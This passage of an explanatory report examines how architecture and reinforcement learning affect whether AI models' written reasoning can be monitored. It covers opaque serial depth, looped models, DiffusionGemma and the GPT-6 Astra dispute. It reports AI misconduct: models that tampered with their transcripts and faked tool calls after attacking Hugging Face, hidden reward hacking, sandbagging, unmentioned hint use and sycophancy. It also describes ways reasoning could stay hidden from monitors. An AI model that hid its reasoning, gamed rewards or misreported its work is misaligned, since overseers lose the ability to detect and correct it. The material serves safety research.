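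vLLM added support for encoder-decoders in August 2024, but only for Facebook's BART. *Encoder/decoder models & feature compatibility* (afeldman-nm, 2024) listed T5 and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, as still unsupported. It described speculative decoding and automatic reuse of stored prompts as difficult and low in priority for encoder-decoders. T5 also had a problem unrelated to having a separate encoder and decoder. It represents word order by adding learned numbers to the attention scores, which none of vLLM's attention routines fully supported.

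The developers then removed much of this support. In March 2025, a rewritten engine called V1 became the default. An early vLLM guide described V1 as "optimized for decoder-only transformers" and listed encoder-decoders as temporarily dropped. In July, *v1: Add Whisper encoder-decoder model support* (russellb, 2025) added Whisper to V1, with the reuse of stored prompts turned off, and disabled the tests for BART.

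By September 2026, Whisper was the only encoder-decoder with built-in support in vLLM. BART and Florence-2, a model for images and text, worked through a plugin. The vLLM guide listed other encoder-decoders as removed, a label it used for features that would return only if demand was strong. The scheduler in vLLM's V1 engine treats prompt and output tokens the same way, which makes several speed improvements easier to combine. This design suits models that process all tokens in a single causal stack, but not encoder-decoders that process prompt and output tokens in different stacks.

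Hugging Face's training library TRL, which von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020) created, supported encoder-decoders for longer. In 2025, when version 0.24 was the latest stable release, Hugging Face's *Models* documentation page still listed a class for training models such as T5. The class adds an output that estimates future reward, which PPO needs. But according to Hugging Face's *Releases*, the developers moved PPO to an experimental section in version 0.26, while much of the new work was on GRPO, which does not need this output. According to a TRL migration guide, some model classes were gone by version 0.29, released in February 2026, but the guide does not name them, so it is unclear whether the encoder-decoder class was among them. Hugging Face's comparison of libraries covers many features, including images, agents and memory-saving methods, but has no entry for encoder-decoders.

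Other software gave encoder-decoders more support. NVIDIA extended TensorRT-LLM, its inference library, to T5, BART and UL2 models, including large ones split across several GPUs. NVIDIA has also added fine-tuning for encoder-decoders to its training software, with a small T5 model as the example. According to its release notes, however, this feature lacks the main methods for splitting a model across GPUs, which makes it unsuitable for very large models.

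These software gaps at first resulted from the dominance of decoders. RL4LMs could already train T5 with PPO in 2022, and vLLM's early developers most likely supported decoders first because those were the models people wanted to run. The gaps may since have discouraged others, particularly universities and small companies, from trying encoder-decoders. They explain much less about the choices of OpenAI and Google, which have their own software. Google, for example, applied RLHF to encoder-decoder Gemma models in 2025.

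### The cost of leaving

Whether reinforcement learning has made decoders harder to replace depends on how much it adds to the cost of switching to another layout.

Developers can convert existing decoders into other architectures, so the cost of pretraining a new model is not the main obstacle to using them. In 2022, Wang and colleagues turned a causal decoder into a model that read its input in both directions and restored missing text. It learned this task 3.3 times as fast as a model trained from scratch. The encoder-decoder Gemma models also quickly matched the performance of the decoders they were converted from. The dominance of decoders therefore helps the development of other architectures by providing strong models to start from.

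Developers can also add software support when there is enough demand. In early 2025, vLLM V1 did not support Mamba models, which replace attention with a different mechanism, but it later supported them fully. In 2026, vLLM announced built-in support for DiffusionGemma, the first diffusion language model it supported natively. Mamba was easier to support than an encoder-decoder because it still processes the prompt and answer as one causal sequence, but DiffusionGemma required the engine to handle a new way of generating text.

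Missing software is a bigger obstacle for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't sample from the model and so doesn't need a fast inference engine. Suppose sampling takes 80% of the time in each reinforcement learning step with vLLM, and a model that vLLM doesn't support samples five times as slowly. Each step would then take 4.2 times as long, even if the update were just as fast. A small team comparing layouts would have to accept this delay or write its own inference software before it could learn whether an encoder-decoder was better.

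This is the most plausible way reinforcement learning has helped entrench decoders, but there is no direct evidence that it changed anyone's decision. Evidence could come from a team that abandoned an encoder-decoder because sampling was too slow, or from internal documents in which a laboratory gave this reason for keeping a causal model. Firefly's delay in supporting ChatGLM is the closest documented case, but it concerned supervised training.

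Lack of interest could explain the missing experiments on long reasoning just as well as missing software. TensorRT-LLM can already run T5 and UL2 models quickly, but this is only weak evidence against software as the main obstacle, because a team would still have to connect TensorRT-LLM to a training library. Full vLLM support for T5Gemma would be a better test. If reinforcement learning projects on encoder-decoders followed soon afterwards, missing software was probably holding them back.

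## Calculations of how much reasoning can stay unwritten

Sampling one token at a time slows training but makes a model's reasoning easier to follow. In a standard decoder, a result computed in a late layer can get back to the first layer only as a sampled token. A model that needs a long chain of dependent steps therefore has to write some of them down.

### The text bottleneck

The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* makes the argument by tracing the paths that information can take through the network. In a decoder with 60 layers, layer 30 stores a key and a value at every position, and layer 30 at later positions can read them. The result then passes up to layer 31. Information can move to later positions or higher layers, but never to lower layers, so no path through the stored vectors is more than 60 layers long, even if it crosses thousands of positions. To start again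 at layer 1 with a result from layer 60, the model has to sample a token and read it back. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore allows up to 600,000 layers of sequential computation, but never more than 60 without a token in between.

According to the theorems on serial computation, some problems need more sequential steps than one forward pass provides, and the model has to write out intermediate steps to solve them. This limit comes from autoregressive sampling, so it also applies to encoder-decoders. Their encoder only somewhat lengthens the longest chain of computation the model can do without writing.

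The argument limits how many sequential steps an unwritten computation can have, but not how much the model computes in total. The cache holds far more information than the text. Over 10,000 positions, a model can carry out thousands of shallow parallel computations unrelated to the words it is writing, and use the results at later positions. Any computation that fits into one forward pass, such as adding 5 and 6, can also stay unwritten.

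The model also doesn't have to use words in their ordinary sense. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) cite proofs that a transformer can in principle hide a computation inside normal-looking text, and expect that deliberate fine-tuning could eventually produce this. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence of such hidden reasoning in that model.

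### Gradients that stop at the token

Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect written reasoning to use ordinary words. A policy gradient starts at the sampled tokens and treats them as fixed data, so no gradient flows back through them from later computation.

Suppose the model writes that two cans of 3 make 6 and then uses the "6" to reach 11. If a gradient could flow back through the "6", training could find and make the small change to that message that would most help the later layers, whether or not a person could still read the result. Coconut, which passes hidden vectors from step to step, is trained this way. With sampled tokens, training can only compare texts that the model wrote, and the model learned to write from human text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research,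 describes backpropagation through a model's messages as an especially likely way to make them unreadable.

Blocking this route removes only one of the pressures towards a private code. If an odd abbreviation happens to appear in successful answers, the update will still make it more common. Gradients from later tokens also reach earlier hidden states through attention, so training still shapes what the model stores in its cache.

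Pachocki argues that if developers reward only the outcome and do not supervise the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. He adds that leaving the reasoning unsupervised is getting harder, because models now mix it with messages and tool calls that developers do have to supervise.

### Counting the steps between tokens

The number of layers is a rough measure of how much sequential computation fits between tokens, but in an unfamiliar design it may be unclear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use circuit depth instead. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations with one or two inputs each, and count the operations on the longest path. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. A unit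 that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

They then mark certain points in the circuit as readable, normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points that does not pass through another one. Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit excludes a lookup table, which would be shallow but impossibly large to build. Finding the shallowest circuit is likely infeasible for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds from circuits that researchers can construct.

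For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for a text of T tokens. The bound rises only from 4,450 at 1,024 tokens to 4,490 at the maximum of 32,768. The bound for the largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, is 11,662.

These figures depend on what counts as one operation. For the same 1-billion-parameter model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives a depth of 5,728. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, mainly because they count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation. Only ratios between figures calculated in the same way mean much, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

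They also give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of each token's vector, S is the length of the text, and the logarithms are rounded up. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The other rows multiply the result by the number of passes that hidden vectors can link without text.

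| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | 4,920 |
| The same decoder, looped four times per token | 19,680 |
| Coconut-style reasoning with 1,000 hidden thoughts | 4.9 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer writing 10,000 tokens | 49 million |

The full-bandwidth model also writes a token at every step, but its depth is very high because a long computation can run through the hidden states instead of the text.

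Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Looping a model four times would add as much depth as about seven years of that growth.

The measure can also overstate how much reasoning can stay unwritten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly normalizes groups of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 operations to its longest path. Those steps involve no learned parameters and could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their definition.

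### Which states count as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether a state is readable by testing whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that state alone, or by considering what training optimized the state for. Pretraining and RLHF both push text towards what people write or like to read, so its words should keep their usual meaning. Reinforcement learning on task success also pushes text towards what is useful to the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this effect is still much weaker than that of pretraining in current models, but that a large increase in reinforcement learning could make the chain of thought less readable.

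Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that a company could apply before training a model. Their version, called NLS depth, counts a state as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- In pretraining, the model learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The state contains only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with a known function.
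- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data.
- No gradient passes back through the state from later computation.

They think the last condition follows from the others, but state it separately because it is important. The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer trains one network to turn hidden vectors into long passages of text and another to turn the text back into vectors. The passages might look like English, but the model would be using them as a code for its internal state.

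This version is stricter than the original about mixtures of tokens, such as the 0.9 of "11" and 0.1 of "12" in soft thinking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count such a mixture as readable, because it is built from tokens and ordinary training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never encountered mixtures in pretraining. They also exclude invented tokens that have no meaning in any human language, even though the model samples these one at a time like other tokens.

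The newer version, however, is more lenient about reinforcement learning. No ordinary amount of it affects NLS depth, even if the chain of thought becomes garbled or developers train the chain of thought directly. Sheffield and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Nobody can predict before a run how much training will make the text unreadable, and any cut-off would be hard to define. Requiring legible text would also encourage companies to train the chain of thought to look clean, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

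As a result, an observer can learn much more from one model's reasoning than from another's, even if both have the same NLS depth. For example, one may have had 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other had 10,000 and now writes in a private shorthand. Depth also stays the same if training teaches a model to do several formerly written steps in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting depth alongside direct measurements of monitorability, meaning how well an observer can infer relevant facts about a model from what it writes or does.

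### DiffusionGemma's intermediate states

After each pass over a block of text, DiffusionGemma carries forward the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that mixes the vectors of possible tokens according to their probabilities. A person can read the tokens but needs further work to read the mixtures. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a Google DeepMind study from June 2026, gives upper bounds on unwritten reasoning for texts of 256,000 tokens. The bound changes by a factor of about 26 depending on whether the mixtures count as readable.

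| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure assumes 48 passes per block, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

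To test whether the mixtures carry information that people cannot read, the team removed most of their content. At each position, they kept the probabilities of only the most likely tokens and spread the remainder evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Keeping eight tokens, or all tokens with a probability above 3%, matched the unmodified model's performance on tests of code, mathematics and science. The model evidently did not need the information in the probabilities that were removed for those tasks.

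The team then examined the surviving tokens on 800 user prompts. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of them matched or resembled the final token at the same position or within ten places of it, even in the first passes. Most of what the model passes on is therefore guesses about its upcoming text. With eight tokens per position, many fitted no category. The team thinks these are mostly noise, because the other seven tokens add little when the model is already confident in one, but it could not rule out that they carry some reasoning.

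Even if each state is readable, the final text may leave out a necessary step. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 still did about equally well on a set of monitorability tests. One likely reason is that the answers ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma connects each block to the next through ordinary text.

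The Google DeepMind team warns that its result may not hold for other models. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the vectors between passes towards those of real tokens, and a large amount of outcome-based reinforcement learning could make its hidden states much more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because it passes on continuous vectors. The two views are compatible because the team tested one finished model, while Sheffield and colleagues judge a design in advance. But a company would report a multiple of about 1 under one rule and nearly 30 under the other.

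### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer, and would therefore reveal less of its reasoning. The article, quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were concerned that developers might take the technique much further.

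Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains that a looped model can still write a chain of thought, and that the loops only add computation before each token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, wrongly states that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. The article also quotes an early reaction from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

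Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say whether Astra had loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

The reply reassured some critics, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He had called the report very bad if true, but now described the increase in depth as minor. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI's later models may have been shallower. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

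At equal depth, loops are probably no worse for an observer than layers. A 32-layer model that runs twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs once, and its repeated weights may restrict what it can compute. But developers can change the number of loops later. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra had a "dial" that was set low for now and could easily be turned up. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a blog post about the report, he asked OpenAI whether Astra could work at much greater depth with little or no extra training, whether its ability to reason without text had jumped, and whether the design would make it natural to increase depth greatly in later models.

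Published models suggest that more loops are not always worthwhile. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and could run with 64. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest looped model mentioned in the post at 20 billion parameters, uses two. These figures come from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post's author, who had not read most of the papers. The summary cites no direct test of high loop counts at the scale of leading models. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, found that a third run improved the model too little to justify the extra computation.

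How a looped model uses its cache could matter more than how many times it loops. Normally each loop stores its own keys and values. If the first loop at a new position could read what the last loop stored at earlier positions, the model could return results to the bottom of the stack without turning them into tokens. Depth would then grow with the length of the text, as in a full-bandwidth transformer. Sheffield and colleagues note that the paper on Huginn proposed a shared cache of this kind. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing the cache between loops, which halved the cache's size but made the model worse.

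Many critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. Such a standard would need an agreed limit.

### How low a limit would have to be

The safety researcher Fabien Roger had earlier proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable words. He counted about 400 operations in one pass of GPT-3, so his limit would allow about 250 passes between readable tokens. His count is much coarser than that of Sheffield and colleagues, whose formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000. On their scale, his limit would be about 2 million.

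Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind offer little protection. He had asked experts in circuit complexity, who had so far agreed that a depth limit achieves much only if it is very low. If a model could run hundreds of steps before each token, he wrote, the limit would be "a fake bound". The post's author takes him to mean hundreds of layers, which would be only a few times the depth of an ordinary large model. The theorems on serial computation do not resolve this, because they describe how the required depth grows with the size of a problem, not what depth is safe for a particular model.

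The post cites a study of how long a task, measured in human working time, models can complete without a chain of thought. That length doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If loops worked as well as layers, doubling the depth would increase that length about sixfold. The post's author, who was involved in the study, is not very confident in the figure and expects loops to help less than layers do. The post also includes a less alarming estimate by Joey Yudelson, who commented on a draft, that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a sabotage test.

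A model may not need to plan a whole scheme without writing. If it could work out a convincing way to tamper with its transcript without writing it down, it might then reason at length where no monitor was looking. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and investigators later found that they had tampered with their transcripts, including by faking tool calls. The post's author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is not enough to work out a convincing method unwritten, but that ten or twenty times might be.

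Even with a limit on its depth, a model can also get better at using the depth it has. Pachocki writes that better pretraining has made models much more capable even without written reasoning, and he had already said that the decline in monitorability did not depend on changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues, however, say that the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear and that greater depth could have contributed significantly.

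## Tests of whether reinforcement learning keeps the written reasoning readable

Models with the same architecture can differ a lot in how useful their written reasoning is to a reader, so researchers have to test the text itself.

### Legible, faithful and monitorable

Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is monitorable if a monitor, usually another language model, can use it to detect what matters about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated.

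Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability don't always go together. Suppose someone adds a note with the answer, 11, to Roger's tennis-ball problem, and the model copies it. If the model then writes "5 + 6 = 11" as though it had worked this out, the reasoning is legible but unfaithful, and a monitor looking for copied answers will probably miss the copying. If the model admits in French that it copied the note, the reasoning is faithful but useless to a monitor that can't read French. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) uses a similar example to explain that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model.

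Reasoning can also be monitorable without being completely faithful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that uses 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without writing it down. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation. The researchers care about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability, partly because complete faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure.

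A reward for the final answer neither requires nor rules out any of these properties. A correct answer earns the same reward whether its reasoning is clear or obscure, and admitting to the copied note doesn't change the reward.

The reward favours text that helps the model reach the right answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work by Guan and colleagues, argues that this should in principle help monitors, as long as training doesn't penalise the model for what it writes in its reasoning. But it also lists ways that training could do harm. Limits on length encourage the model to write less. The model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers, even if nobody grades the thoughts. Random noise in the updates may also gradually change the text.

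### Hints that models use without mentioning

The simplest tests plant a hint in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

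The team also trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. The model's reasoning mentioned hints more often as training began, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Copying a hinted answer takes very little sequential computation, so a model can do it without writing about it. These low rates are therefore consistent with the argument that models must write down long computations. The tests show that a monitor can't conclude an influence was absent because the written reasoning doesn't mention it. They are less informative about schemes that take many steps to work out.

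### OpenAI's test suite

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, called monitoring written reasoning promising but possibly fragile. It urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Doing so requires a way to measure monitorability, and Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations with 24 task environments for this purpose.

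Their intervention tests extend the method of planting hints. The researchers change something in the prompt, sample the model many times with and without the change, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the behaviour. They give the monitor the same instructions for every sample, including the statement that the change was present, which is false for half of them. The monitor can therefore only tell the cases apart by what the model wrote.

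Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a small number of theorems. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find evidence that the model used a valid method. In one sample, the model seemed to be using the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about division with remainders, but its text was confusing and never named the theorem.

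Outcome tests use behaviour that a program can check. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes all the tests, the model must have tampered with them. The monitor then checks the reasoning for signs that the model decided to do so.

The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that detects 80% of the cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that always raises an alarm scores zero. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if a model used the hint in only 1% of its answers, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time. The product doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so researchers can compare a model at different points in training even if it cheats more often at some points than at others.

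Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though far from perfectly. Monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model changes its moral judgements to please the user. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that read only the actions and final answers. Monitorability also tended to rise when a model reasoned for longer. Developers can set reasoning length at deployment, so they can use it to improve monitoring without retraining the model.

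Follow-up questions also helped. When the researchers asked a model whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, it reasoned again before replying, and this new reasoning gave monitors more information than the reply alone.

OpenAI measured monitorability during two of its own large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is direct evidence that reasoning can remain usable for monitoring after a lot of training on outcomes, but it comes from only two runs, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs could still do damage.

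One test did seem to show a decline. It measured sandbagging, or deliberately giving wrong answers, after a prompt that gave the model a reason to do so. Guan and colleagues later traced the decline to noise. They had sampled each problem 30 times with the reason and 30 times without it. Even if the reason had no effect, the model would by chance give more wrong answers with it on nearly half of the problems. The original method counted all of those problems as sandbagging that the monitor should detect. Late in the run, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so many of the supposed cases were ordinary mistakes.

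The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect on a problem is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. Using the same samples for both would favour problems where chance had exaggerated the effect. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems passed the check, so the team no longer reports a score for those steps. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that a monitor would have caught sandbagging late in the run.

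OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to about 100, and gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the small model takes extra computation or slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A larger network can compute more between tokens, so this result fits the argument about unwritten computation. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results were far from the trend.

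### Conditions for improvement under RLVR

The early rise in OpenAI's runs raises the possibility that RLVR improves monitorability as a side effect. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both of which had already learned to write long reasoning from examples. They trained copies of each model with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Different copies learned from different data, including instruction-following tasks, which test whether an answer respects constraints in the request.

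A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the monitor, mostly in tests with planted hints. The table shows changes in the product of the true positive and true negative rates, averaged over both models and over tests of science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
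| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Average monitorability improved early in training with every kind of data, but the size of the gain and the later changes varied a lot. Some results worsened despite the higher averages; for example, training Qwen3-4B on science made it significantly harder to monitor on the code and sandbagging tests. The early gains are probably somewhat too high, because Xiong and colleagues took the best result from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

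Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. After 600 steps on the other kinds of data, 600 steps on instructions brought the best score to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model. Without instruction data, the best scores were 0.542 and 0.420. Mixing all the data from the start gave 0.633 and 0.500 in 800 steps, so for Qwen3-4B the order made almost no difference.

Better performance on tasks did not reliably come with better monitorability, and in some cases one rose as the other fell. Problems too hard for the model gave negligible gains. A higher limit on the length of reasoning during training improved performance but seemed to reduce the gain in monitorability. OpenAI found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. The two results don't conflict, because OpenAI compared the same model at different levels of effort, whereas Xiong and colleagues compared models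 trained under different limits.

The team links the improvement to less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt. It did not find that the answers depended more strongly on the reasoning. This suggests a limit to how far the result generalizes. A model that attends more to its prompt will probably mention a hint there more often, but it may be no more likely to reveal a plan it formed itself.

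### What moved OpenAI's two proxies

These tests measure whether a monitor succeeds with a particular finished model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines abilities that could make monitoring fail, and uses two of them as proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, because a model that can do a task this way leaves less for a monitor to read. The second is controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning text on request, for example by avoiding a certain word. A model with good control could in principle keep revealing thoughts out of that text.

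The study covers four influences. Two of them, pretraining and architecture, affected what models can do without written reasoning. This ability improved with some changes to the architecture and as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

In December 2026, draganover, in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the models fine-tuned from them can do without written reasoning. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so the correlation fits Pachocki's remark that better pretraining has improved this ability. Larger networks usually have lower perplexity and also more layers, so a correlation across models doesn't show how much of the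 ability comes from better prediction itself.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data both affected controllability and could increase it. Model-generated data is training text written by other AI systems, which can include examples of their reasoning. It may increase controllability because a model that has learned from many such examples treats reasoning as another style of writing that it can adjust.

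The result for reinforcement learning is surprising given OpenAI's earlier work. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning, rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. According to The Decoder, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduced it by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI took this as good news, because models that lack this ability might also be unable to disguise their reasoning.

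Both findings can be right if the effect depends on the training tasks. A model trained only on mathematics problems gets no practice in adjusting its reasoning on request, and may lose some of its ability to do so. Training that rewards following detailed instructions could strengthen that ability. This is a guess, but it would complicate the advice to add instruction-following data, because the same data might make models mention hints more often and also give them more control over what they mention.

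Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini models control their reasoning text better than OpenAI's do, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on controllability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test did not yet exist.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though it calls the two proxies imperfect. The proxies measure what a model can do, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps. The conclusion is therefore compatible with the stable scores in OpenAI's two earlier training runs, which describe how models behaved in 2025. The proxies indicate how much later models could depart from that behavior.

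### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Astra gives the forecast some support. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for the model reports that monitoring its reasoning works substantially less well than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes, so both proxies moved in the expected direction along with monitorability.

OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and denies that architectural changes or direct pressure on the reasoning text caused it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) supports the capability explanation by noting that a more capable model makes fewer intermediate mistakes and needs fewer tokens to recover from them, and that earlier research had already found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable. The paper's argument for an architectural cause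 is that the extra computation in a looped model may reduce its need to write.

The public evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right for Astra. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so architecture can matter even if it mattered little for Astra. Comparing looped and ordinary models of equal ability would be more informative than comparing Astra with Sol, because those two probably differ in many ways.

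The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. In December 2026, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Grading the reasoning text

The reinforcement learning described so far rewarded answers. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the update favours reasoning that scores well, whether or not it describes what the model is doing. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can remove the signs of misbehaviour from the reasoning while the misbehaviour continues.

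In the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Cheng quotes, Google reports on a small existing training run, separate from any production model, in which the grader could see the reasoning. During training, features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly, became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

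In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout. Grading the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, since training on the answers alone did not produce it. But this is only one pair of small runs, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a large model or with another grader.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of some models, but not GPT-5.5, to graders. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading the reasoning during reinforcement learning. It has built a system that detects such accidents and has used it to check earlier runs.

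Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* argues that the evidence is consistent with substantial harm as well as with little or no harm. OpenAI measured how much the visible reasoning affected the grader's scores and could not distinguish the effect from zero. That result only sets an upper limit on the effect, and an effect below the limit could still add up over a long training run.

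Suppose, for example, that a slight bias in the grader lowers the odds of a revealing remark by 0.1% at each training step. A comparison of a few thousand scores might easily miss this bias, but after 5,000 steps the odds would have fallen by a factor of about 150. Real training would probably not push so steadily in one direction, but the example shows why the grader's scores alone can't settle whether the model changed. Tests of the trained model matter more, though their value depends on whether the test tasks bring out the behaviour that the training affected.

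The incident and Google's experiment are therefore consistent with each other. Grading the reasoning can do clear damage, but brief or weak exposure to grading may do no damage or too little to detect.

### Training for monitorability

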